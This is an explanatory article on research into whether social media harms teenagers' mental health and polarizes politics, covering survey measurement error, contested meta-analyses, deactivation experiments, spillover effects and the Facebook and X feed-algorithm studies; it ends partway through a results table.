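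Sceptics and campaigners can both describe the same data accurately, because heavy social media users can have twice the risk of depression even when heavy use explains very little of the variation in who is depressed. Haidt, in *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness*, prefers to compare groups, and notes that girls who spend more than four hours a day on social media have two to three times the depression rate of girls who spend an hour or less. Imagine 1,000 teenagers, of whom 100 are heavy users. Twelve of the heavy users are depressed, and so are 54 of the other 900. The heavy users' risk is 12%, twice the others' 6%. Yet heavy use explains only about 0.5% of the variation in who is depressed, because most depressed teenagers are not heavy users and most heavy users are not depressed. If heavy use caused the whole difference in risk, it would be responsible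 for six of the 66 cases, or 9%.

### Can people say how much they use social media?

Nearly all these surveys ask people to estimate their own use. HomeNet's researchers had already found that such estimates matched automatic records poorly, and a larger body of evidence now confirms this. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled 66 comparisons of self-reported and software-logged use, covering about 52,000 people, and found an average correlation of 0.38. The average estimate was within 5% of the logged average in only three of 49 comparisons, and the rest were evenly divided between overestimates and underestimates. Questionnaires on "problematic" or addictive use correlated even more weakly with logged use, at 0.25.

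If these errors were random and the logs accurate, surveys would find an association only 0.38 times as large as the true one, so a reported 0.05 would mean a true association of about 0.13. But Parry and colleagues cite evidence that the errors are related to how much people use their devices and how they feel. If depressed teenagers overestimate their use more than others do, the surveys exaggerate the harm. Nobody can correct for this yet, particularly for teenagers, who were the participants in only two of the 66 comparisons.

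Survey questions can also be too crude. In Twenge's survey, the most frequent social media use that teenagers could report was "almost every day", which described most of them by 2015. A girl who checked Facebook for ten minutes a day was put in the same category as one who spent six hours on it, so the survey could not have detected a harm that affects only the heaviest users.

### Two reviews of the evidence

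A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the research in December 2023. It found too little evidence to say that social media changes adolescents' health "at the population level", according to the National Academies' *To Minimize Harms and Maximize Benefits of Social Media to Adolescent Health*. It also found that social media can both harm and benefit teenagers, and that much of the research can't show whether social media affects health or health affects the use of social media.

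This finding is about the quality of the evidence rather than the size of any harm, but people soon drew conclusions about policy from it. The Los Angeles Times' *Science doesn't yet support broad restrictions on teens' access to social media* (2023) quoted Linda Charmaraman, a researcher outside the committee, who wanted more conclusive evidence before any sweeping limits. Her caution may be wise, but it leaves the burden of proving harm on those who want limits, and one could equally ask the companies to prove safety.

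Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, examined 25 reviews of research on young people's technology use and mental health. They searched for reviews published since 2020 and, from 3,403 results,选择 the relevant ones that had received the most attention online. Most of the research in these reviews had measured each participant only once, and its results varied widely. Eleven of the 12 systematic reviews had assessed the quality of the studies they covered, but only four had taken quality into account in their main findings. Two of the meta-analyses found smaller or more consistent effects in better studies, as one would expect if poor methods had produced some of the apparent harm.

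Ranking by online attention is a sensible way to find the reviews that influence public debate, but it doesn't find the best ones. Mansfield and colleagues are also participants in the dispute. Two of them, including Przybylski, declared that they were contributing to a research collaboration with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, at the invitation of an independent body. (Haidt has written a bestselling book that blames social media.) Mansfield and colleagues want research on AI to avoid the same mistakes, and warn in particular against asking children how many hours they spend using it. AI will be part of many apps that children already use, so they may not know when they are using it, and an hour of homework help is very different from an hour with an artificial companion.

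### The dispute over experiments

Randomised experiments should settle some of the disagreement. In dozens of them, researchers have asked some participants to quit or cut down on social media while others carried on as usual. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, pooled 27 such experiments in 2024 and found that the average effect on mental health was not statistically different from zero.

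Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch divided the same experiments by length. In *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* (2024), published in their newsletter After Babel, they argued that experiments lasting several weeks consistently improved mental health. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues also reanalysed the 27 experiments by length, and concluded in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* that reducing or giving up social media benefits mental health. A reasonable argument for dividing the experiments this way is that people who have just given up a habit may feel restless for a few days, so a one-week experiment could miss a benefit that comes later.

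But analysts who group experiments after seeing the results can often find a grouping that gives the answer they expected, and splitting 27 mostly small experiments leaves few in each group. Jané (2024), in *A Statistical Interrogation of "The Case for Causality, Part 1"*, said he knew nothing about research on social media, then criticised the regrouping and, to a lesser extent, Ferguson's original analysis. Haidt and Rausch made significant changes to their article in response to him and others. When another analyst, David Stein, published a further critique of Ferguson, Jané accused Stein of the same fault in *Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this* and began his own meta-analysis, which he planned to update as new experiments appeared.

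The estimates differ less than the tone of the argument suggests. *Researchers agree on a solid consensus*, a summary by the sceptic Males, puts Ferguson's estimates below 0.08 standard deviations, Jané's first estimate below 0.09, and the highest estimates from Stein and from Haidt and Rausch at about 0.20.

The experiments also share weaknesses that regrouping them cannot remove. Most participants were young adults, so the results may not hold for 13-year-olds. Participants knew they had given up social media, so those who expected to feel better may have reported that they did. Each person quit while their friends stayed, so the experiments didn't test what happens when everyone quits.

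### The case for harm

Haidt and Rausch make the fullest current case that social media harms young people in *The Case Against Social Media*, published on After Babel in April 2026. Two weeks earlier, a Los Angeles jury had found Meta and Google liable for harming a young user, and thousands of similar lawsuits were pending. Haidt and Rausch ask whether the platforms are safe products for young people and whether they have harmed whole populations. A product can be dangerous without visibly affecting national statistics, so the first question doesn't depend on what caused the rise in depression.

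Three of their seven lines of evidence are testimony, from young people, from the adults around them and from inside the companies. In Meta's own research, one in three teenage girls said that Instagram made their body-image problems worse, while one in five said it made them better. But people can be wrong about what makes them unhappy, and many parents and teenagers have read that social media is to blame, which may influence what they say. Testimony is much better evidence of what happened to people than of what caused their unhappiness. In another internal survey, 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week, a harm that can be established without a specification curve.

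Haidt and Rausch estimate that 5.7 million American adolescents have this experience every week. For 13% to come to 5.7 million, there would have to be about 44 million users, more than three times the number of Americans aged 13 to 15. They seem to have applied the 13% to a much wider age group, including people who don't use Instagram. The correct number could still be more than a million.

The other four lines of evidence concern depression and anxiety. Besides comparisons of heavy and light users, Haidt and Rausch cite a 2025 meta-analysis of 32 experiments in which cutting down on social media reduced symptoms, although most of the experiments lasted only a week or two. They also cite an unpublished 2020 experiment by Meta, in which people who left Facebook or Instagram for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Finally, they note that young people's mental health worsened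 in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States as fast internet arrived, especially among girls and young women. This comparison captures effects on whole communities, but fast internet also brought games, pornography and streaming video, so social media may not be the only cause.

Haidt and the developmental psychologist Candice Odgers have long argued about the remaining line of evidence, studies that follow the same teenagers over time. After Babel's *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression* compares their positions. Haidt expects heavy use to come first and depression later. Odgers thinks that teenagers who are already struggling turn to social media more, or use it differently. Haidt and Rausch cite a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 in which heavy use predicted later symptoms. In another large American study, increases in use predicted later depression, while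 earlier disorders did not predict later use. That is evidence that Odgers's explanation is incomplete, though some other studies find effects in both directions. The second study doesn't rule out confounding, since a new school or a divorce could increase a child's social media use one year and cause depression the next.

### The case against

Serious sceptics argue that nobody has shown social media to be a major cause of the rise in mental illness, not that it is harmless. In *The great rewiring*, a review of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, Odgers (2024) wrote that science did not support the book's claim of an epidemic caused by digital technology. Odgers also feared that blaming social media would distract people from the real causes.

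The best version of this argument combines three findings. The average association is small and tends to shrink when researchers adjust for how teenagers were doing at the start. The experiments found small effects, though the participants were adults who knew what they had given up. If smartphones and redesigned apps had made social media steadily more damaging, its association with poor well-being should have strengthened over the years, but Mansfield and colleagues cite research that found no strengthening between 2005 and 2017. That is a good test of Haidt's account, although the data end before TikTok became popular.

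Some sceptics overstate their case. In the title of a separate meta-analysis, Ferguson and colleagues (2025) state that there is "no evidence" of a correlation between the time teenagers spend on social media and their mental health problems, but an average near zero across mixed studies is compatible with a clear correlation among the heaviest users. In the British survey, 14-year-old girls who spent five or more hours a day on social media were 2.65 times as likely to be depressed as those who spent less than one. Haidt and Rausch call averaging different technologies, ages and outcomes "blending", and say that it makes the harm look smaller. Przybylski and Vuorre (2025), whose work they had criticised, replied that the charge rested on a misunderstanding of their methods, and denied having combined all years into one result.

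On current evidence, social media exposes many teenagers to serious harm from other people, and heavy use probably makes some of them more depressed. The claim that it caused most of the rise in teenage depression after 2010 remains much weaker, because it is true only if the effect is large, applies to most teenagers, and grew as depression rose.

### How large an effect matters?

Several of these disagreements are about facts, and better data could resolve them. Logs of actual use would show whether depressed teenagers overestimate their screen time. Frequent measurements of the same children would show whether trouble at school comes before or after heavy use, and so whether studies should adjust for that trouble. Large experiments with teenagers, with breaks of different lengths planned in advance, would show whether longer breaks help more.

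Even after all of that, researchers would still disagree about whether 0.20 SD is a trivial effect. Males calls it trivial, as many psychologists would by convention. But the rise in girls' depressive symptoms between 2010 and 2015, which started this debate, was only 0.27 SD, and the rise among all teenagers was 0.15 SD. Anyone who thinks 0.20 SD is too small to matter should therefore also think there was not much of a crisis to explain. If scores follow a bell curve and 16% of teenagers are above the threshold for serious symptoms, an increase of 0.20 SD for everyone would raise that share to 21%. Ferguson's upper figure of 0.08 SD would raise it to 18%, which would still mean many more people with serious symptoms in a large country, if the effect is real.

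Whether an effect of that size justifies action depends on the action's downsides, including what teenagers would lose. Orben thought the effects in the surveys were probably too small to warrant a change in policy, while Twenge told the US Senate that the minimum age for social media should be 16. They could disagree about policy even if they agreed on every number.

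## Why does a study's answer depend on when it is done and how many people it covers?

Most experiments on social media test what happens when a person quits while their friends stay, but critics usually worry about what happened when a whole generation joined over several years. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* calls one person's quitting a local intervention and mass adoption a global one. Even a flawless experiment on a local intervention can give the wrong answer about a global one, because early users may differ from later ones, people are affected by their friends' use as well as their own, quitting may not undo the effects of joining, and the products keep changing.

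### Who joins first

The first users of a platform have usually chosen to join early, or belong to a group that its owners picked. An early study estimates the average effect on those people. That average can change as others join, even if the effect on each person stays the same. Suppose extraverts gain from going online and introverts lose, as the HomeNet follow-up suggested. If extraverts join first, early studies will find a benefit that later shrinks or disappears.

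Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other elite universities before it reached less selective colleges. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022) that students at the early colleges came from richer families but had worse mental health, even before Facebook arrived. They also estimated that Facebook did the most harm to students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics put them at high risk of mental illness. If that is right, a study of the first few colleges would have overestimated the harm to students in general.

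Volunteers for experiments are an unusual group too. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) invited 10.6 million Facebook users. About 53,000 agreed to take part and leave Facebook for up to six weeks for $150, and the main analysis included 19,857 of them. The results exclude anyone who refused to leave at that price, and Facebook may affect those people most.

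### One pupil or the whole school

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform affects pupils' wellbeing in two ways. Using it lowers a pupil's own wellbeing by 0.02 SD. Other pupils' use lowers everyone's wellbeing, perhaps because they stop meeting after school, by 0.20 SD times the share of pupils who use it:

change in wellbeing = −0.02 × own use (1 or 0) − 0.20 × share of peers who use it

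In a school where 90% of pupils use the platform, a user loses 0.02 SD from her own use and 0.18 SD from other pupils' use, or 0.20 SD in total. If she quits alone, she gets back 0.02 SD. If the platform disappears, she gets back 0.20 SD, ten times as much, and a classmate who never joined gets back 0.18 SD.

A larger experiment within the school would not reveal this. If researchers paid a random half of the users to quit, the share of users would fall from 90% to 45%. Everyone would gain 0.09 SD, and the quitters would gain a further 0.02 SD. The researchers would compare the quitters with the remaining users, find a difference of only 0.02 SD, and conclude that the platform hardly matters. Their comparison would miss the 0.09 SD gain because both groups shared it.

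Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, illustrate the general argument with a power grid. In their example, nobody knows whether high demand causes blackouts, so engineers raise demand at a few randomly chosen substations. The rest of the grid compensates, and there is no blackout. If they raise demand at many substations, the whole grid fails, including the substations they left alone. In both cases, the two groups of substations have the same outcome, so a naive analyst would conclude that demand has no effect on blackouts. Such experiments assume that treating one unit doesn't affect the others, and spillovers break that assumption.

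Whether social media's spillovers are as large as those in the school example has to be measured, but they can be large. In the 2010 voting experiment on Facebook, the researchers estimated that the notice produced more than four times as many votes through close friends as directly.

One-person experiments can also exaggerate a platform's benefits or harms. Suppose the platform does no harm, but a girl's friends use it to arrange their weekends. If she quits alone, she misses the plans and feels worse, so the platform seems to be good for her. If they all quit, they would arrange their weekends some other way and she might lose nothing. The experiment can exaggerate harm if her friends still tell her about the plans, because she then enjoys the peace of being offline while keeping a benefit of the platform that she would lose if everyone left.

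### Users who would rather it did not exist

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tried to measure the difference between quitting alone and quitting together. They recruited more than 1,000 students at US colleges and used real payments to find out what value the students put on four weeks of TikTok or Instagram. They asked about three situations:

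- The student leaves and everyone else stays. Users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram.
- The student leaves for payment, knowing that the researchers are paying all the other participating students at the university to leave too. The price fell to $40 and $36.
- The researchers deactivate the accounts of all the participating students, including this one. Users wanted no compensation for this. On average they would pay $28 to have it happen on TikTok and $10 on Instagram.

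By the last measure, 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users would prefer that their platform did not exist. Many said they stayed because they feared missing out. Students without an account would pay even more to have others leave, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram, which is hard to explain unless other people's use bothers them. The researchers repeated the exercise with navigation apps to check whether students simply disliked technology companies, and students wanted to keep those apps. Bursztyn and colleagues reached the same overall conclusion in the version published in 2025.

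The mass departure was hypothetical for most participants. The researchers promised to carry it out at a university if two-thirds of its students signed up, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of that at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely were keener for everyone to leave, so the doubt probably didn't cause the result. But the study measures what students want, and they may be wrong about how they would feel. Some may also disapprove of how their classmates spend their time, and the comparison with navigation apps would not detect that motive. The study is good evidence that the payment people require to quit alone overstates what a platform is worth to its users, but it doesn't show that their mental health would improve if everyone left.

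### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Braghieri and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect on a whole community. They recorded when Facebook opened at 775 colleges and matched those dates to more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey from 2000 to 2008. Students needed a college email address to join, so a whole college gained access at once. By September 2005, about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile.

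The researchers compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that did not yet have it. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of permanent differences between colleges and of trends that affect all students. It assumes that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed by the same amount at both groups of colleges.

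After Facebook arrived, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations, with a plausible range of about 0.02 to 0.15. The researchers equated this to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%, or to about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The survey did not ask who used Facebook, so the estimate averages over users and non-users. It therefore includes any harm that students suffered from their classmates' use, though it would be less suitable for studying the effect of a person's own use.

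Braghieri and colleagues compared their estimate of the effect of Facebook's arrival on severe depression, 0.07 SD, with the 0.09 SD improvement on a similar question in a 2018 experiment in which individuals left Facebook while their friends stayed. If most of the harm came from spillovers, Facebook's arrival should have had a much larger effect than quitting alone. The two estimates were similar, which is some evidence against numbers like those in the school example. The evidence is weak, as the researchers recognised, because the two studies involved different people, methods and versions of Facebook.

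Eckles (2023), who has worked for Facebook and Twitter, doubted the study's main comparison in *thefacebook and mental health trends* because it relies heavily on the colleges that got Facebook first, such as Harvard and Duke, and those that got it last, such as community colleges. Before Facebook existed, students in the first group already had worse mental health than those in the last, by about as much as the effect the study attributes to Facebook. The mental health of groups that start so far apart may also change differently over time. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 SD, which could be due to chance, although the drop itself could be too.

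Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out the most vulnerable students would lower the estimate even if the harm was real. They had also compared students at the same college, at the same time, who had had access to Facebook for different numbers of semesters. Those with more exposure had worse mental health, and this comparison doesn't depend on mental health at Harvard and a community college changing in step. However, comparing students within one college cancels out much of any effect Facebook had on all of them, as in the school example. This comparison is therefore stronger evidence that Facebook harmed individuals than that it harmed the college as a community.

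### Starting and stopping

Deactivation experiments study people who stop using a platform, and readers often assume that the effect of stopping is the reverse of the effect of starting. Bak-Coleman and colleagues illustrate the mistake with Duolingo, the language-learning app. Long-time users who stopped for a week would remain about as fluent as before, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, once a power grid has failed, reducing demand at some substations won't bring them back. Both are examples of hysteresis, in which a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions.

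Short experiments should be worse at detecting some effects than others. Leaving Facebook can change within days how much someone knows about the news or how anxious they feel, but a dislike of the other party that grew over ten years may not fade in a month. The experiments show roughly this pattern.

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 2,897 people to leave Facebook or stay on it for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who left felt slightly better and scored 0.19 standard deviations (SD) lower on news knowledge. Their policy views were 0.10 SD less polarized, and they disliked the other party 0.06 SD less, though the latter difference could have been chance.

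The 2020 experiment was much larger, with 15,585 Instagram users in addition to the Facebook sample. A randomly chosen 27% stayed off for the six weeks before the presidential election. The rest stayed off for only one week, so that both groups were paid to quit. Leaving Facebook reduced political participation by 0.17 SD, mainly because people posted less and signed fewer petitions online. It also reduced knowledge of the news by 0.10 SD. Views on policy did not measurably change, and the experiment ruled out effects larger than 0.04 SD.

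Affective polarization fell by 0.03 SD on both platforms, which was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. Americans' affective polarization has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978. If the estimate were right, five extra weeks away from Facebook would have undone about a year and a half of that growth, so the experiment cannot rule out an effect that would matter over time. The experiment also did not test life without social media. People who left Instagram had been spending about 16 minutes a day on it, and they spent about eight extra minutes a day on other social apps.

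In the third experiment, Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021, *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*) asked people in Bosnia and Herzegovina to leave Facebook for a week in July 2019, around the commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide. They predicted that people who left would think better of other ethnic groups. Instead, those who left had a lower regard for other groups than those who stayed, by 0.24 standard deviations, although they were also less anxious.

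Asimovic and colleagues suggested that the effect depends on what people do instead of using Facebook. People who left spent more time with friends and family, and in many Bosnian towns nearly everyone belongs to the same ethnic group. The fall in regard for other ethnic groups came almost entirely from the less mixed towns. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers thought of comparing towns after seeing the main result. Of the 556 people they randomised, only 353 finished, and more dropped out of the group told to leave Facebook. Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023), in *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*, repeated the experiment in Cyprus and found no overall effect on attitudes to other ethnic groups. The difference between mixed and unmixed surroundings appeared again, but only among people who took part in 2021. The reduction in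 anxiety held up better.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite the clash between the American and Bosnian results as a sign that experiments on individuals cannot settle such questions, but there are more ordinary explanations. The Bosnian sample was small, and its main result did not replicate. Disliking another party is also different from disliking another ethnic group. The two American experiments had similar results for affective polarization, at 0.06 and 0.03 SD, and differed only on policy views. Allcott and colleagues suggested that leaving Facebook made less difference in 2020 because voters were hearing about politics from so many other sources, or that the surveys asked about different issues.

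### Findings that expire

If the first of those explanations is correct, the 2018 finding on policy views was true in a midterm year but no longer true two years later. Munger (2019) argues in *Knowledge Decays* that this is a general problem for research on the internet. Social scientists build knowledge by combining studies done at different times, which works only if the things they study stay much the same. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger adds that if researchers can't apply a finding to the future as rigorously as they established it, the rigour of the original study is "simply performative".

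The college study covers Facebook's spread through colleges, when the site had profiles and lists of friends but no feed of posts or general photo sharing. Braghieri and colleagues warned that their estimates did not directly apply to later features. They nevertheless calculated that Facebook's arrival could explain about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019. The calculation assumes that students' use did not change much after 2005, that Facebook's effect stayed the same, and that harm does not accumulate. Later redesigns make it doubtful that the effect stayed the same, and the researchers' own finding that harm grew with exposure counts against the assumption that it does not accumulate. They called the assumptions strong, and the 24% is better read as an illustration than as an estimate.

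*Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, a reply to Munger, argues that he may be too pessimistic about research in practice. His argument applies most strongly to researchers who refuse to make assumptions about how the future will resemble the past, but most people who use research have to make them. They can at least state their assumptions, which is easier when a study explains why an effect happens than when it reports only an average effect. Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook did the most harm to students who might compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. If comparison with peers was the cause, a later app that shows people their friends' parties should do similar harm, and one that mostly shows videos by strangers should do less, a prediction that researchers can test.

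### Can anyone test claims about a whole society?

These arguments can make claims of harm impossible to refute. Critics of social media can count an experiment as evidence of harm if quitting helps, and if it has no effect, they can reply that the harm occurs at the level of society or that a month was too short to undo it. For example, Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that even a zero effect on votes in 2020 would have been consistent with Facebook influencing voters, because people had formed their opinions of Trump over years. That is true, but it means that no result from the experiment could have been evidence against that kind of influence. Anyone who dismisses null results on these grounds should be equally wary of extrapolating from positive ones.

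Bak-Coleman, Amy Orben, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues accept that some questions cannot be answered. Nobody can observe what American politics would be like without Facebook, just as nobody can observe an America that never adopted the car. They think researchers should stop asking whether the world would be better off without social media and test specific changes to platforms instead. To study effects on society, they recommend triangulation, which means combining experiments, observational studies and mathematical models. These methods have different weaknesses, so if they all produce the same result, it is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them.

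This is reassuring only to the extent that the weaknesses really are different. Many of the quasi-experiments on hate crime, trust and mental health could be wrong for the same reason, if places that got a technology early tend to differ from places that got it late in ways that researchers miss.

Models are most useful when they make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a model of how false posts spread, fitted to data from the 2020 US election. It predicted that Community Notes, a system in which users attach corrections to misleading posts, would do little to reduce people's exposure to misinformation. A note has a large effect on the post it labels, but influential accounts spread many posts before a note appears, and many posts never get one. A later observational study found that the notes were indeed too slow to significantly reduce engagement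 with misinformation.

The most direct test of spillovers would randomise whole communities. For example, researchers could randomly assign schools to have none, a third, two-thirds or nearly all of their pupils leave a platform for a year. Comparing leavers with stayers in the same school would show the effect of a pupil's own use, while comparing stayers across schools would show the effect of other pupils' use. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no social media experiment in which all of a participant's friends and family received the same treatment.

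If the effects are as large as in the school example, such an experiment would need about 2,500 pupils in 25 schools, half of the schools with the platform and half without, to have an 80% chance of detecting a collective effect of roughly 0.20 SD. This assumes that researchers survey 100 pupils in each school and that differences between schools account for 2% of the variation in wellbeing. Detecting the individual effect of 0.02 SD with the same reliability would take nearly 80,000 people. The hard part would be persuading whole schools to leave the platform, though Bursztyn's results suggest that many students would be more willing to leave if the others did too.

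There are also cheaper tests. If other people's use causes most of the harm, non-users should be worse off in schools where nearly everyone is on a platform than in similar schools where few are. Researchers could use surveys to look for this now, although confounding would be a problem. Australia's decision to restrict children's use of social media could provide another test if researchers say in advance how much improvement they expect, in which age groups and by when. Comparing children just above and just below the age limit would not be enough, because they share friends and the comparison would miss a benefit that spread from one group to the other.

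None of these tests would capture every effect. If 25 schools gave up a platform for a year and their pupils felt no better, someone could still argue that the wider culture had not changed, or that a year was too short. But the experiment would have ruled out a large harm that comes from schoolmates using the platform and fades within a year after they stop, and anyone who had blamed social media for such a harm should become less confident that it exists.

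## What did experiments on feed algorithms show?

Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend that researchers change platform features and test the effects. Of these features, the algorithmic feed, a stream of posts that the platform's software chooses and orders, has attracted the most suspicion. The usual alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. If algorithms make people more extreme or hostile, switching them off might help.

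In 2023 the largest experiment on whether feed algorithms change people's attitudes found that they didn't. Critics have since disputed what the experiment showed about the posts people see. Later experiments on X (formerly Twitter) suggest that its result on attitudes is narrower than many readers thought.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, a team of academics and Meta employees, randomly assigned consenting American users to either a chronological feed or the normal algorithmic feed. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, a period that included the presidential election.

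People used the platforms less without the algorithm. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, participants with the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time each day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, a difference of 21% between the two groups' total time. Some of the lost time went to TikTok and YouTube. A widely used guide to the research, Iyer (2023), *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, mistakenly gives the fall in time as 73%.

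What people saw on Facebook also changed a great deal:

- The share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, and there was more political content in general.
- The share of uncivil content fell by almost half.
- Sources that shared the user's politics supplied 48.1% of content instead of 53.7%, and sources from the other side 18.7% instead of 20.7%. Moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences made up the difference.

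The researchers nevertheless found no significant change in political knowledge, participation, or polarization, whether on policy or in feelings about the other party.

The experiment could have missed an effect equal to a year's growth in Americans' affective polarization (about 0.021 SD), but probably not one equal to five years' growth. Eckles (2023), in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, noted that the standard errors were 0.01 SD or more, so the plausible range extends at least 0.02 SD either side of each estimate. Before seeing the results, he had written down predictions of at most 0.02 SD for the survey outcomes. In the more precise of two analyses, he did find one effect, a fall of 0.035 SD in news knowledge among people with the chronological feed.

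The same project tested two other changes to Facebook's feed. In one experiment, the researchers removed all reshared posts. Participants saw less political news and knew less about current events, but their polarization did not measurably change. Eckles reports an estimate for affective polarization that ranges from a fall of 0.005 SD to a rise of 0.030, so removing reshares is unlikely to make people less hostile. In the other experiment, the researchers cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes they had chosen in advance.

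Large changes in the feed may have left attitudes unchanged for several reasons. Iyer recounts that the researchers suggested three months might be too short. They also pointed out that participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, which influenced what those friends found and shared. The effects of the changes might also have cancelled out. A chronological feed showed participants more content from untrustworthy sources, which might increase hostility, but less uncivil content, which might reduce it.

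Many people read more into the results than this. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, cited them as part of research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful affective polarization. According to the journalism magazine CJR, some of the researchers strongly disagreed with that description. Even Munger, who had warned that findings about the internet expire quickly, hoped the chronological-feed experiment would be "the nail in the coffin" of what he considered the wrong criticisms of the algorithm.

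### Sixty-three emergency changes

The experiment compared the chronological feed with Facebook's algorithmic feed, but Facebook did not run its usual algorithm throughout. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The changes affected the control group, which had the algorithmic feed, partway through the experiment. The 2023 paper did not report them.

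This matters most for the finding on untrustworthy content. Guess and colleagues had reported that its share was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one (the same gap as the rise of more than two-thirds from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one). Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues counted views of articles from more than a thousand news outlets over about a year. From election day on 3 November 2020 until early March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of all news views was about 24% lower than before. They concluded that the emergency changes might explain much of the 40.9%, so that figure may overstate how much Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from false news.

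The effect of the emergency changes can be roughly estimated. The experiment ran for 40 days before election day and 51 days from then on. Suppose the changes reduced the untrustworthy share of the algorithmic feed by 24% for those 51 days and did not affect the chronological feed. Without them, the gap between the two feeds would have been about 32% instead of 40.9%. If they had instead been in force for the whole experiment, the gap without them would have been about 22%. To explain the entire gap, the changes would have had to cut untrustworthy content by nearly three-quarters after election day. On these assumptions, the usual algorithm still showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would have, but by a smaller margin than the paper reported.

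The assumptions are shaky, because the two teams measured different things. Bagchi and colleagues used an outside organisation's ratings of news outlets and measured shares of news views, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from any account with two or more reports against it. The 24% is also a before-and-after comparison with no control group. If Americans read more mainstream news while the election result was in dispute, the untrustworthy share would have fallen even without Meta's changes. But if false claims about voting multiplied after the election, as Bagchi and colleagues suspect, the changes may have had a larger effect than 24%. Outsiders can't work out which of these happened, because Meta has not published the timing and effect of most of the 63 changes.

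Guess and colleagues replied that their conclusions stood. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, they said that their results were always relative to the algorithm in use at the time and that readers should not extend them to other periods. They added that they had acknowledged in the original paper that changes to the algorithm might affect the interpretation. They defend the experiment fairly, but they also concede the critics' main point, which was about how people were using the result.

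The journal Science, which published the paper, took a similar position. Its editor in chief, Holden Thorp, told the Wall Street Journal that the paper didn't need a correction but that its readers needed to know about the concerns, particularly with another election approaching (quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*). In the accompanying editorial, *Context matters in social media*, Thorp and Vinson (2024) wrote that research on social media was complicated and required even more attention.

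The criticism is much weaker against the finding on attitudes. To overturn that finding, critics would have to show that Facebook's usual algorithm would have polarized participants more than the emergency version did, and by enough to create a difference from the chronological group. Bagchi and colleagues did not measure attitudes. They argued only that the emergency changes might have influenced other outcomes in the study if those outcomes are related to exposure to untrustworthy sources. The experiment provides some evidence against this, because participants with the chronological feed saw far more untrustworthy content for three months and their attitudes didn't measurably change. A 24% change in the control group's exposure probably wouldn't matter more, unless the emergency changes also removed something with a stronger effect, such as angry posts about the election count.

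### Switching the algorithm on

Guess and colleagues tested what happens when people stop using an algorithmic feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that also tested what happens when people start. The researchers didn't need the company's help, because X let users choose between an algorithmic tab, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". In July 2023, they randomly assigned active American users to one of the tabs and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final sample was 4,965 people, about 85% of whom said they had used the assigned feed always or most of the time.

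Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological feed. Random assignment therefore created two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, the researchers compared those they switched to the algorithmic feed with those who stayed on the chronological one. Among the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed, they compared those they switched to the chronological feed with those who stayed on the algorithmic one. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers on the political questions mean more conservative answers, and the p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the switch had no effect.

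| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| All views on policy and current news | 0.124 (p = 0.004) | 0.017 (p = 0.453) |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111 (p = 0.016) | 0.035 (p = 0.150) |
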